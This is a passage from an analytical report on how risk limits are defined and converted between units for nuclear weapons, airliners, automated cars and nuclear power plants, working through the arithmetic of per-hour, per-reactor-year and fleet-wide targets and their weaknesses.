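The limit for accidents is conditional, so converting it to an annual risk requires an estimate of how many weapons are exposed to accidents each year. Donnell counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. The first was in 1950 and the most recent, according to Weaver, was in 1980, when a missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas. That is about one accident a year over the period. Some accidents exposed several weapons, with four bombs on each of the aircraft at Palomares and Thule. Assuming one accident a year and four weapons in each gives roughly four exposures a year.

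| Source of risk | Arithmetic | Permitted risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments | 10,000 weapons × 1/1,000,000,000 ÷ 30 years | 1 in 3 million |
| Accidents, 4 exposures a year | 4 × 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Accidents, 100 exposures a year | 100 × 1/1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With four exposures a year, the two criteria together allow a chance of about 1 in 230,000 per year, nearly all of it from accidents. The 1957 limit for large ready weapons allowed about 1 in 500 per year for 1,000 such weapons, but it also covered human error and sabotage.

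The estimate depends on what counts as an exposure. If the limit applied once per accident, a crash involving four bombs would have a combined limit of 1 in a million. Including minor events could raise the number of exposures, and the military may not know about all of them. In 2008 a maintenance crew at a missile silo in Wyoming discovered that a fire had burned there five days earlier. The heat had destroyed cables leading to the missile, but the warhead was undamaged.

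The military can also reduce the risk without changing the weapons, by exposing fewer of them to accidents. It did this when it ended the round-the-clock bomber flights the day after the Thule crash. A limit per accident does not reflect that reduction.

### Designing for one in a million

Nobody could confirm the criteria by testing complete weapons. Wolfgang estimates that demonstrating even a 1 in a million failure rate for one safety device would require testing tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons. Donnell adds that no number of destructive tests would be enough, because nobody knows all the accidents that might happen.

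Sandia responded with an approach called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, which grew out of experiments in which its safety engineers burned and crushed components. Contrary to engineers' assumptions about how weapons fail, circuit boards could melt and make new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers used three principles to look for designs that would fail safely in any such accident, rather than trying to predict each one.

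The first is isolation, in which a barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation and keeps out electricity and other energy that could set them off. The weapon must still work when its crew intends to use it, so the barrier has openings controlled by switches called strong links.

Incompatibility makes an accident very unlikely to open those switches. A strong link responds only to a complicated pattern of signals that engineers designed to differ from anything a short circuit or lightning strike might produce. The weapon does not store the pattern, and the wrong pattern locks the switch permanently in its safe position.

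No barrier survives every fire, so the third principle is inoperability. The weapon cannot detonate without a part called the weak link, which fails at a much lower temperature than the barrier and the strong links. Wolfgang compares the strong link to a steel lock and the weak link to an ice cream bar, which melts long before the lock softens. Engineers can measure each link's failure temperature in a laboratory, and the order of failure should hold for a wide range of fires.

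Two independent safety subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents would both fail once in a million accidents, and three would all fail once in a billion. Engineers can test a subsystem for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 much more easily than for 1 in a million. Donnell says that a weapon needs at least three independent subsystems, usually two for abnormal environments and one for normal ones.

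Multiplying the probabilities is also the weakest step because, as with the backup pumps, the failures may not be independent. If one in every thousand failures of each subsystem came from a common cause, the combined probability would roughly double, to 2 in a million. Weaver acknowledges that independence becomes harder to achieve as designs become more complex. A hot enough fire is a common cause that defeats both strong links. The claim of 1 in a million then depends on confidence that the weak link will fail first, rather than on a measured failure rate.

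The experiments and physics support this confidence much better than the assumptions they replaced did, but they cannot establish the exact figure. Stevens writes that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". He still treats the agreed thresholds as pass-or-fail limits and gives a design no credit for being safer than they require. He thinks designs that pass should compete on factors such as cost, size and weight. Sandia's later policy, which Donnell quotes, also calls on designers to make the likelihood of unacceptable consequences as low as reasonably practicable.

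The new designs reached the stockpile slowly because the criteria applied to new and refurbished weapons, and the military and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for changes to the rest. In 1990, more than twenty years after Walske's letter, only half of American weapons had Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a 1991 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that most of the stockpile would need modification or retirement to meet modern criteria, and that for some weapons the data for a credible safety analysis did not yet exist. The figure of 1 in 230,000 per year is therefore for a stockpile in which every weapon meets the criteria, and many American weapons did not at the time.

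## Targets per hour of operation for airliners and automated cars

Aviation regulators state their safety targets per hour of flight because an airliner may fly for ten hours a day. The best known target limits the probability of a failure that would bring down an airliner to one in a billion per flight hour. European regulators also set a target per hour of operation for automated cars. It is less strict, and the main test for those cars is a comparison with human drivers.

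### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, gives the history in its guidance to manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British officials reached the figure in three steps:

- Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
- The officials roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours.
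- They assumed that an airliner has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours.

A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures or errors, such as the loss of all hydraulic power. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

The third step was for convenience. The Concorde standard had limited all catastrophic failure conditions together to one per 10 million hours, but checking that total meant analysing every system on the aircraft. Equal shares let engineers assess each failure condition separately. *AMJ 25.1309*, an older version of the European guidance, calls the number 100 an arbitrary assumption. According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) still explains its figure from the same starting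 point.

The limit of one in a billion therefore applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. An airliner with 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each at the limit, could crash once per 10 million hours because of system failures. With 300, it could crash three times as often and still comply. The FAA also accepts values up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" one in a billion. Three hundred conditions at three times the limit would cause 0.9 crashes per million hours, which is almost the rate for all causes that the British officials started from. The total also depends on how engineers list the conditions. If they split one condition into two, each gets its own limit of one in a billion, which raises the total allowed for the same aircraft.

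Most failure conditions are probably well below the limit, because the FAA also requires that no single failure, however unlikely, should cause a catastrophe. At least two things normally have to go wrong. This protection disappears if a backup has already failed and nobody has noticed. Where designers can't eliminate such hidden failures, the FAA accepts a design in which the backup's failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than 1 in 1,000. A backup valve that fails once per 100,000 hours would need a check every 100 hours. If the main valve fails no more than once per million hours, the chance of losing both stays within 1/1,000 × 1/1,000,000, or one in a billion per hour.

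The calculation leaves out many causes of crashes. Separate rules cover the aircraft's structure and engine parts that burst, and the FAA's definition of external events excludes sabotage. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify pilot error. If pilots can recognise a warning and the response is not too demanding, the manufacturer may assume that they respond correctly, which in effect sets the probability of pilot error in such cases to zero.

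As with Europe's limit for air traffic management, the hourly basis makes the target easier to meet for aircraft that make long flights. Engineers usually calculate the probability of a failure during a flight of average length and divide it by that flight's length in hours. Suppose a fault matters only at landing and has a probability of 5 in a billion per flight, so that passengers face the same risk from it however long the flight is. On an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights, this is 0.5 in a billion per hour, which meets the target. On an aircraft that makes one-hour flights, it is 5 in a billion per hour, which fails even with the threefold allowance.

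### The figure and its verbal definition

The American regulation requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable" but gives no figure. The FAA defines the term as not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of one type, and Sassofia gives EASA's definition in almost the same words. Less severe failures have looser definitions, and the guidance gives an hourly figure for each.

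The table compares the verbal descriptions with the figures, assuming that each aircraft flies 60,000 hours in its life and that one failure condition occurs exactly as often as its limit allows.

| Severity | Verbal definition | Limit per flight hour | Events in the life of 500 aircraft | Events in the life of 5,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Several times in the life of a number of aircraft | 1 in 100,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
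| Hazardous | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million | 3 | 30 |
| Catastrophic | Not anticipated in the life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion | 0.03 | 0.3 |

For 500 aircraft, the last two figures fit the words well. Three events are "a few", and nobody would anticipate an event with a 3 per cent chance of ever happening. For 5,000 aircraft, the figures are too loose. A single catastrophic failure condition has a 26 per cent chance of occurring at least once, and a fleet of aircraft with 100 such conditions each, all at the limit, would be expected to have 30 crashes. Reducing the chance for one condition to 1 per cent would require a limit of about 1 in 30 billion per hour.

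The figure suited Concorde better than it suits a mass-produced airliner. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service. If each had flown 60,000 hours with 100 failure conditions, each at the limit, the expected number of crashes across the fleet would have been 0.08. The FAA has kept the same figure for aircraft built by the thousand.

The FAA's stated objective is for catastrophic failures to be so rare that none is anticipated across all the large airliners and transport aircraft to which the standard applies. But the FAA approves one aircraft type at a time, so in practice a manufacturer has to consider only its own. Each new type brings a new allowance for catastrophic failures, and nobody has to show that the allowances for all types together are acceptable.

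The FAA says that its figures are not goals or expectations for accident rates. It has kept them because aircraft designed with them, and with the rule against single failures, have proved acceptably safe in service. The 30 crashes are what the limits would permit, not a forecast, and one in a billion is closer to a design target than to a limit on accidents. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough to classify it as "extremely improbable".

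EASA plans to use the same figure for electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. A small aircraft may have far fewer than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, in which case the same limit per condition would allow it a lower total risk than an airliner. But if air taxis became common, there could be many more of them than airliners. If 50,000 air taxis each flew 1,000 hours a year and had 20 catastrophic failure conditions at the limit, the fleet would have one expected crash a year from these causes.

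### Counting crashes for the whole fleet

Aviation authorities sometimes estimate how many crashes to expect across a whole fleet. Boeing made such an estimate in the 1990s, when it projected a crash almost every week. The FAA made one for a single aircraft type after the October 2018 crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, in which a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

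The FAA completed its analysis on 3 December 2018. It concluded that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of an assumed fleet of 4,800 aircraft, FlightGlobal reported. The FAA put the expected deaths at 2,920.9, according to Gizmodo, or about 195 per crash. Over a service life of 30 to 45 years, 15 crashes amount to one every two or three years.

The same danger looks small when expressed as an hourly rate. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew 60,000 hours, the fleet would fly 288 million hours, and 15 crashes would be one per 19 million hours. That rate is well below the one severe accident per million hours used in deriving the FAA's limit. But it is about 50 times the limit for a single failure condition, which would allow 0.29 crashes over the same number of hours.

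The FAA did not ground the aircraft at that point. It had already issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond, and Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) quotes the agency as saying it used the analysis to validate that decision. On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing total deaths to 346. The FAA then made a second assessment and grounded the aircraft.

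At one crash every two or three years, the chance of another within about three months of the analysis was 8 to 12 per cent, and it should have been lower still because most of the 4,800 aircraft did not yet exist. One crash does not prove the estimate wrong, but the assumption about crews is a more direct reason to think it was too low. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports an assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, amid a confusion of alarms. If one crew in ten failed instead, and crashes rose in proportion, the estimate would have been 150 crashes rather than 15.

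Assumptions about pilots had also affected the original approval. According to a 2019 review by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic because it expected pilots to counteract it. By the FAA's figures, this made the limit 1 in 100,000 per flight hour instead of 1 in a billion. A manufacturer can therefore loosen a target by a factor of 10,000 if the regulator accepts its judgement of what the crew will do. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which followed an instruction from Congress, asks manufacturers to document such assumptions more clearly, including pilots' response times.

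The fleet estimate gave the number of people who would die if the regulator did nothing, which the hourly limit does not address. Unlike an hourly limit, it required a forecast of the fleet's size and life. The forecast could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the conclusion, because even seven or eight crashes from one known flaw would be far more than the verbal definition allows.

### An hourly figure for automated cars

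Fleet size matters even more for cars. A million cars, each operating 500 hours a year, accumulate 500 million hours every year, more than the 300 million hours that 5,000 airliners would fly in their entire lives at 60,000 hours each.

In a footnote, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion for putting fully automated vehicles on the market. The Commission based this figure on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. Manufacturers may use a different measure if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

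The European figure is similar to the target of one crash per 10 million flight hours for all of an airliner's systems together, but it counts deaths rather than crashes, each of which may kill more than a hundred people. It also includes the deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles. It applies to the automated driving system as a whole, rather than to each kind of failure separately.

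The table shows how many deaths the figure would permit. The robotaxis (driverless taxis) operate for 4,000 hours a year and the private cars for 500.

| Fleet | Hours of operation per year | Deaths permitted per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 private cars | 750,000 | 0.075 |
| 1,500 robotaxis | 6 million | 0.6 |
| 1 million private cars | 500 million | 50 |
| 250 million private cars, about as many as in the EU | 125 billion | 12,500 |

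The first two rows reflect another part of European law, which has limited driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. This crudely limits total harm, whatever the hourly rate, but the limit is incomplete because vehicles accumulate from year to year and each new type gets its own 1,500. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission prepares to lift the limit, starting with cars that park themselves. These may go no faster than 30 kilometres per hour, and the regulation requires them to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path. If the Commission later lifts the limit for robotaxis without changing the indicative figure, the permitted deaths will grow in proportion to the fleet.

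An hour is also a less natural measure for a car than for an airliner. One death per 10 million hours is one per 500 million kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres per hour, but one per 200 million kilometres at 20 kilometres per hour in city traffic. A limit per kilometre would better serve a passenger who wants to get across town. The hourly rate also depends on which hours count. A robotaxi that waits at the kerb with its driving system switched on could add hours of operation with almost no risk, which would lower its hourly death rate without making any journey safer.

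Car engineers already use hourly targets for electronic hardware. The international standard ISO 26262 sorts hazards into classes according to how severe they are, how often drivers encounter the situation and how easily they can control it. The target for random hardware failures is less than 1 in 100 million per hour of operation for the most demanding class, and less than 1 in 10 million for the class below. Like the aviation figure, each target applies to one item on a list, here a safety goal such as preventing unintended full braking. Across a million cars operating for 500 hours a year, the stricter target would allow up to five failures a year for each safety goal, some of which would injure nobody.

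Hardware failures may be a small part of the danger from an automated car. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, separates them from attacks on the car's security and from "functional insufficiencies", in which the system is not good enough even though nothing has broken. For example, its designers may not have anticipated a situation, or its sensors may work poorly in certain weather. A car could meet every hardware target and still hit a cyclist it failed to recognise.

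The JRC's guidance tells manufacturers to combine the remaining risks from different scenarios into one figure and compare it with the chosen threshold. The JRC also warns that simply adding up the risks can lead to wrong conclusions, because the remaining dangers arise mostly in rare conditions. The aviation authorities avoided adding up failure conditions by assuming that there were 100. Car makers that adopt the European figure cannot do this, because the figure applies to all the risks combined.

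### As safe as a careful driver

The European figure is the Commission's indicative estimate of how a more general requirement might be expressed as a number. That requirement is relative, meaning that it limits a new technology's risk by comparison with what the technology replaces. The 2022 regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if it is higher, for the people in the vehicle and other road users overall, than the risk from a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

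The target depends on which human driver the automated car has to match. Accident data include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If such drivers account for 5 per cent of driving hours and half of all deaths, and the average is one death per 10 million hours, the other drivers cause about one per 19 million. A million automated cars would then kill 50 people a year if they matched the average driver, and 26 if they matched the other drivers. The JRC acknowledges that the European figure comes from overall accident data and does not account for the performance of competent and careful drivers, which the regulation requires manufacturers to consider where data are available.

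Recent laws use the careful driver as the benchmark for automated vehicles. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The principles must also aim to make the roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations has adopted a similar standard. Its January 2026 draft required automated driving systems to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The forum adopted the final rules on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports.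 The rules come in two sets, to suit countries with different systems for approving vehicles, and the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Britain support them, according to S&P Global.

The UN rules differ from the aviation limit. According to records published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative, who co-chaired the group that drafted the rules, explained that they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management system, monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. This approach can cover dangers that no standard test includes, but officials must judge whether an argument has shown that a system drives as well as a careful human, and two authorities could reach different answers. In September 2026 officials were still working on a document to guide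 interpretation of the rules. The FIA, the international motoring federation, regards the rules as the beginning of a regulatory framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

A less demanding relative target is a positive risk balance, under which automated driving must cause less harm overall than human driving. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted this condition in 2017. It allows an automated car to cause some accidents that a human would have avoided, as long as it prevents more than it causes. A comparison with a careful driver can also be applied to the overall accident rate, or it can be applied to each situation separately, which is much stricter. A car that never speeds or falls asleep could halve deaths and still fail the situation-by-situation comparison because it sometimes stops for no reason on a motorway.

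The evidence from robotaxis mostly concerns the overall rate. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, an American robotaxi operator, compared the crashes of its driverless cars over 56.7 million miles with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Differences this large make it likely that the cars were safer than the average driver on those roads. However, Waymo conducted the study itself, and the estimate for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. The study also compares the cars with all human drivers, so it does not directly show whether they are safer than careful drivers.

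The study also provides little evidence about deaths. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 56.7 million miles take about 2.8 million hours, and the European figure would allow 0.28 deaths in that time. A fleet several times as deadly as that figure permits would still have a good chance of recording no deaths over that distance. Waymo's cars have driven much further since, but confirming a low death rate directly requires a very long record.

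A comparison with human drivers also has to cover the same kinds of roads and conditions. Motorways have fewer deaths per kilometre than other roads, so a car that drives only on motorways can have a lower death rate than the national average without driving well. The JRC notes that crash data are difficult to break down by the particular roads and conditions in which an automated car will operate, and that databases record injury severity in different ways. A manufacturer that can choose its comparison could make the same car look better or worse than a human driver.

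Even a fair average can hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose that human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30 per cent, which meets a target for overall risk, but pedestrians would be in more danger, even though they may never have chosen to ride in an automated car. Regulators can prevent this by requiring an improvement for each group. They also have to decide which victims to count. In May 2026 experts working on the UN rules considered a proposal from the group Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of other road users. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts agreed to discuss it further.

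Human drivers make mistakes largely independently, whereas a faulty software update could affect thousands of automated cars on the same day. A target that compares average rates does not rule out such a common-cause failure, so regulators would need a separate limit on large accidents.

A standard based on human drivers may rise as they get better brakes and automatic warnings, and an automated car that only matches them will then have to improve too. If automated cars eventually replace most human drivers, there will be few left to compare them with, and regulators will have to choose between an old record of human driving and an absolute figure. The JRC suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time, partly because the public is less willing to accept crashes by automated cars than by conventional ones.

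A relative rate does not limit the total number of deaths, because automation may change how much people travel. If automated cars are half as dangerous per kilometre but cheap and comfortable enough to triple the distance people travel by car, deaths will rise by half. The British requirement that roads become safer than they would otherwise be could cover this case only if "safer" refers to the number of people killed, not the risk per kilometre.

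## Targets per reactor-year and per site for nuclear power

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, limits the yearly risk to a nuclear plant's neighbours by comparing it with the risk of death from all other accidents and cancers. Engineers also use separate figures for damage to the reactor itself, stated per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year.

### The 1986 safety goals

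The Commission that heads the NRC adopted its safety goals in August 1986, seven years after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history of the policy, gives two goals in words:

- Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of any member of the public.
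- The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of generating electricity by viable competing technologies, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

The Commission added two numerical objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, meaning death soon after a very high dose of radiation, should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes.

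To turn these percentages into absolute risks, analysts need background death rates. They usually assume that each year about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident and about 1 in 500 dies of cancer.

| Objective | Background risk per year | 0.1 per cent of it | People included in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt death | 1 in 2,000 | 5 in 10 million | Within 1 mile of the site boundary |
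| Cancer death | 1 in 500 | 2 in a million | Within 10 miles of the site |

A target set as a percentage of background risk changes whenever that risk changes. If safer roads halved accidental deaths, the permitted risk of prompt death from a plant would halve too, although the plant would be no more dangerous than before. The nuclear industry's guidance for new designs avoids this by using the fixed figures.

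The risk to the "average individual" is averaged over everyone inside the circle, so somebody who lives at the fence, downwind of the reactor, may face a risk much higher than the limit. In 1980 the NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had proposed limiting the risk to the most exposed person instead. If nobody lives within a mile of the site boundary, analysts must assume that one person lives a mile from it, so that the calculated risk is not zero.

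The calculated cancer risk also depends on the radius over which it is averaged. Earlier drafts used 50 miles, but the Commission chose 10 miles because most of the significant exposure would occur within that distance. If people lived evenly across the region and all the exposure fell within 10 miles, averaging over 50 miles would make the same plant's risk 25 times lower, because the larger circle has 25 times the area.

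The cancer objective refers to a population, but the advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that it in effect limits individual risk. The objective allows ten times as many deaths around a plant with ten times as many neighbours.

The Commission also specified that analysts should compare the objectives with mean estimates, which take account of small chances that the risk is much higher. Suppose an analyst sees a 90 per cent chance that a plant's accident frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year and a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The mean is 0.9 × 1/100,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 9,200. The plant would narrowly miss a target of 1 in 10,000, even though the analyst thinks its accident frequency is probably ten times lower than the target.

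These are goals rather than limits. Travers (2001) told the Commission in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy was not a regulation but influenced other decisions, mainly on whether to require safety improvements at existing plants. The Commission said that a risk above 0.1 per cent would not necessarily be significant. It also decided in 1990 that risk calculations were too uncertain for the objectives to serve as licensing requirements.

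### Core damage and large releases

An estimate of deaths depends on the weather, the evacuation and the doses people receive, as well as on the reactor. For everyday decisions, engineers therefore use two subsidiary figures for events at the plant:

- Core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and may melt, should happen no more than once per 10,000 reactor-years.
- A large early release of radioactive material should happen no more than once per 100,000 reactor-years. "Early" means before the people living nearby can evacuate effectively.

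The core damage figure has more than one origin. The advisory committee proposed it as a goal in 1980, along with a separate limit on large releases after a meltdown. It added the limit because it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence, given hazards such as earthquakes and sabotage, that meltdowns were much rarer than the goal. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, derived the same figure from the number of reactors it expected. It wanted an accident as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only about once in several decades across all of them. At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, a fleet of 200 to 330 reactors would average one such accident every 30 to 50 years. That is two to three times as many reactors as the United States has ever had in service at once.

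The Commission left the core damage figure out of its 1986 statement but endorsed it as a benchmark four years later. The statement did include a guideline of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year for large releases, but it did not define "large". NRC staff spent several years looking for a definition and gave up in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the objectives for deaths.

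The figure for large early releases replaced it in practice. Staff estimated from existing plant studies that 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year would be low enough to meet the objective for prompt deaths. This holds if such a release would kill, on average, no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile (5 in 10 million divided by 1 in 100,000).

The NRC has also used a conditional target under which the containment, the strong building around the reactor, should fail in no more than one in ten accidents that damage the core. Multiplying this by the core damage target of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year again gives 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The conditional target prevents a designer from putting a weak building around a reactor on the grounds that its core rarely melts.

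None of these figures directly limits damage to land. A release that begins after everyone has left does not count as early, but it can still make a region uninhabitable. In *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan*, Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues (2026) argue that safety goals should explicitly limit such releases. They write that radiation from the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan caused limited direct harm to health, but that the accident contaminated a large area and forced residents to move away for years. Japan's regulator has an interim limit of 100 terabecquerels on releases of caesium-137, a long-lived radioactive substance that contaminates soil.

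NRC staff pointed out the same gap in 1997 and 2000, and again after Fukushima. In 2013 the Commission chose only to update its guidance on weighing costs and benefits. It said economic consequences should not have the same regulatory status as protecting public health and safety.

### More plants, more accidents

A limit on the risk to a plant's neighbours stays the same however many plants are built, so the total number of deaths it allows grows with the number of plants. If 100,000 people lived within 10 miles of each plant, the cancer objective would allow 10 cancer deaths a year across 50 plants and 100 across 500. Each neighbour would have the same protection in both cases, except anyone who lived near two plants.

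The subsidiary figures have the same weakness. The table shows how often core damage would occur if every reactor were exactly at the figure.

| Reactors in service | At 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | At 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Once in 100 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| 440, roughly the world total | Once in 23 years | Once in 227 years |
| 1,000 | Once in 10 years | Once in 100 years |

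The historical record is close to the first column. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the subsidiary figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year would give two accidents in that time. There have been three major ones, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. When two are expected, the chance of three or more is 32 per cent, so the record is compatible with the subsidiary figure.

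Counting reactors instead of accidents gives a higher rate, because three cores melted at Fukushima. Five damaged cores in 20,000 reactor-years is one per 4,000. If the five had been independent, the chance of five or more at a rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years would be only about 5 per cent, but the three at Fukushima had a common cause. Including partial melting of fuel at some early reactors would raise the count. The record also mixes very different designs and countries, so it is weak evidence about any particular reactor.

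MIT's 2003 study *The Future of Nuclear Power* called for a core damage rate ten times lower, 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, because it assumed that the world would build many more reactors. With 1,000 reactors, the old figure would allow an average of one accident every ten years, which the public might well refuse to accept even if few people died. The lower figure would allow one per century. The study derived its limit for each reactor from the number of accidents the world can tolerate, whereas the NRC's objectives start from the risk to an individual living near a plant.

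The 1986 policy statement reflects the same reasoning in part, since the Commission said it wanted reasonable assurance that no American plant would suffer severe core damage. The subsidiary figure gives 0.4 expected accidents for 100 reactors over forty years, and a 33 per cent chance of at least one. Lowering that chance to 1 per cent would require a rate of about 1 in 400,000 per reactor-year.

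General Atomics, a reactor company, had made the link to the whole programme more explicit in 1980, when it sorted accidents by how likely they were to happen at all during the expected life of the American nuclear industry. An accident with a frequency of 1 in a million per reactor-year was 99 per cent certain never to happen, which by the Poisson formula implies a programme of about 10,000 reactor-years. If the programme were ten times as large, the same accident would have about a 10 per cent chance of happening, and the company's classification would no longer hold.

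Newer designs may offset some of the growth. In the 1990s American utilities adopted a design objective of 1 in 100,000 for core damage, partly to protect their investment. The Commission praised the objective but declined to make it a requirement. Zheng and colleagues report that Japanese utilities now calculate rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million for their reactors. At those rates, a target of 1 in 10,000 gives an operator no reason to improve. But Zheng and colleagues warn that imposing a target of 1 in a million could tempt utilities to adjust their calculations until the results met the target.

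One proposal combines a fixed upper limit on the risk to people's health with a target for each plant that is stricter than its current estimated risk. Utilities would revise the targets every ten years and commit to physical improvements. This would probably reduce the risk from each reactor over time, but the targets would not change with the number of reactors.

### Several reactors on one site

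People near a plant with six reactors are exposed to the risk from all six. If each reactor met the limit of 5 in 10 million for prompt deaths, the neighbours' risk could reach 3 in a million. The industry's guidance for new designs avoids this by stating the limit per plant-year. But analysts have traditionally studied one reactor at a time, which leaves out both the reactors' combined risk and the possibility that several fail together.

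At Fukushima, for example, three of the site's six reactors were running when the earthquake struck. The tsunami that followed disabled power supplies and cooling equipment that several reactors needed, and the cores of the three running reactors melted over the next few days. Staff had to deal with three accidents at once, and radiation and explosions at one reactor hampered work on the others.

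The NRC has since studied the risk of a double accident at an American plant with two nearly identical reactors (Cooper and Kuritzky 2026, *NRC-RES' Sitewide, All Hazards Level 3 PRA Project*). It began with the combinations of failures that could damage one reactor's core. For each combination, it estimated how often the triggering event would affect both reactors, then applied a coupling factor, the chance that the failures at one reactor would be repeated at the other.

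Suppose that a power cut followed by failed generators damages one core once in a million years, and that the power cut always affects both reactors. The team gave most common-cause failures a coupling factor of 0.2, so this combination would damage both cores about once in 5 million years. For earthquakes, the team generally assumed that similar parts of the two reactors would fail together. The table gives the results per year of reactor operation, with the last two rows calculated from the first two.

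| Event | Frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Core damage at one given reactor, with or without the other | 1 in 8,000 |
| Core damage at both reactors | 1 in 77,000 |
| Core damage at one or both reactors | 1 in 4,200 |
| Core damage at both reactors, if they were independent | 1 in 64 million |

If one of the two cores is damaged, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the other is damaged too. This makes a double accident about 800 times more likely than if the reactors were independent. The figure for one reactor does not account for this or for the higher chance of an accident somewhere on the site.

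Earthquakes account for 53 per cent of the double-accident figure, and loss of cooling water to essential equipment accounts for 25 per cent. Failures of the outside power supply contribute 14 per cent, wind 6 per cent and fires 2 per cent. Having separate reactors helps less as earthquakes get stronger. In the strongest earthquakes the study considered, any accident that damages one core damages both.

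The figures are estimates for the plant as it was in 2012, so they leave out the portable pumps and generators that American plants added after Fukushima, which should lower the risk. The coupling factors are mostly conservative judgements, since there have been too few failures of this kind to measure them. The study's main estimate also covers only reactors running at power. Even so, its figure for one reactor is slightly above the subsidiary figure of 1 in 10,000, which a plant can exceed without breaking any rule.

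### Small reactors and the unit of account

Small modular reactors make the choice of unit more important because an operator installs several small reactors, called modules, instead of one large one, often in the same building. Suppose a country needs 100,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. It could build 100 large reactors of 1,000 megawatts, each at its own plant, or 1,000 modules of 100 megawatts, with four at each of 250 plants. The table shows how often core damage could occur somewhere in the country under a target of 1 in 10,000, counting each damaged core as one event.

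| Target of 1 in 10,000 per… | 100 large reactors | 1,000 small modules |
|---|---|---|
| reactor or module per year | Once in 100 years | Once in 10 years |
| plant per year | Once in 100 years | Once in 40 years |
| 1,000 megawatts of capacity per year | Once in 100 years | Once in 100 years |

Under a limit per reactor, a developer could get ten times as many permitted accidents by dividing the same capacity among ten times as many reactors. A limit per plant is stricter, but an operator could loosen it by spreading the reactors over more sites. A limit per unit of capacity or energy removes both incentives, because it permits the same number of accidents for the same amount of power.

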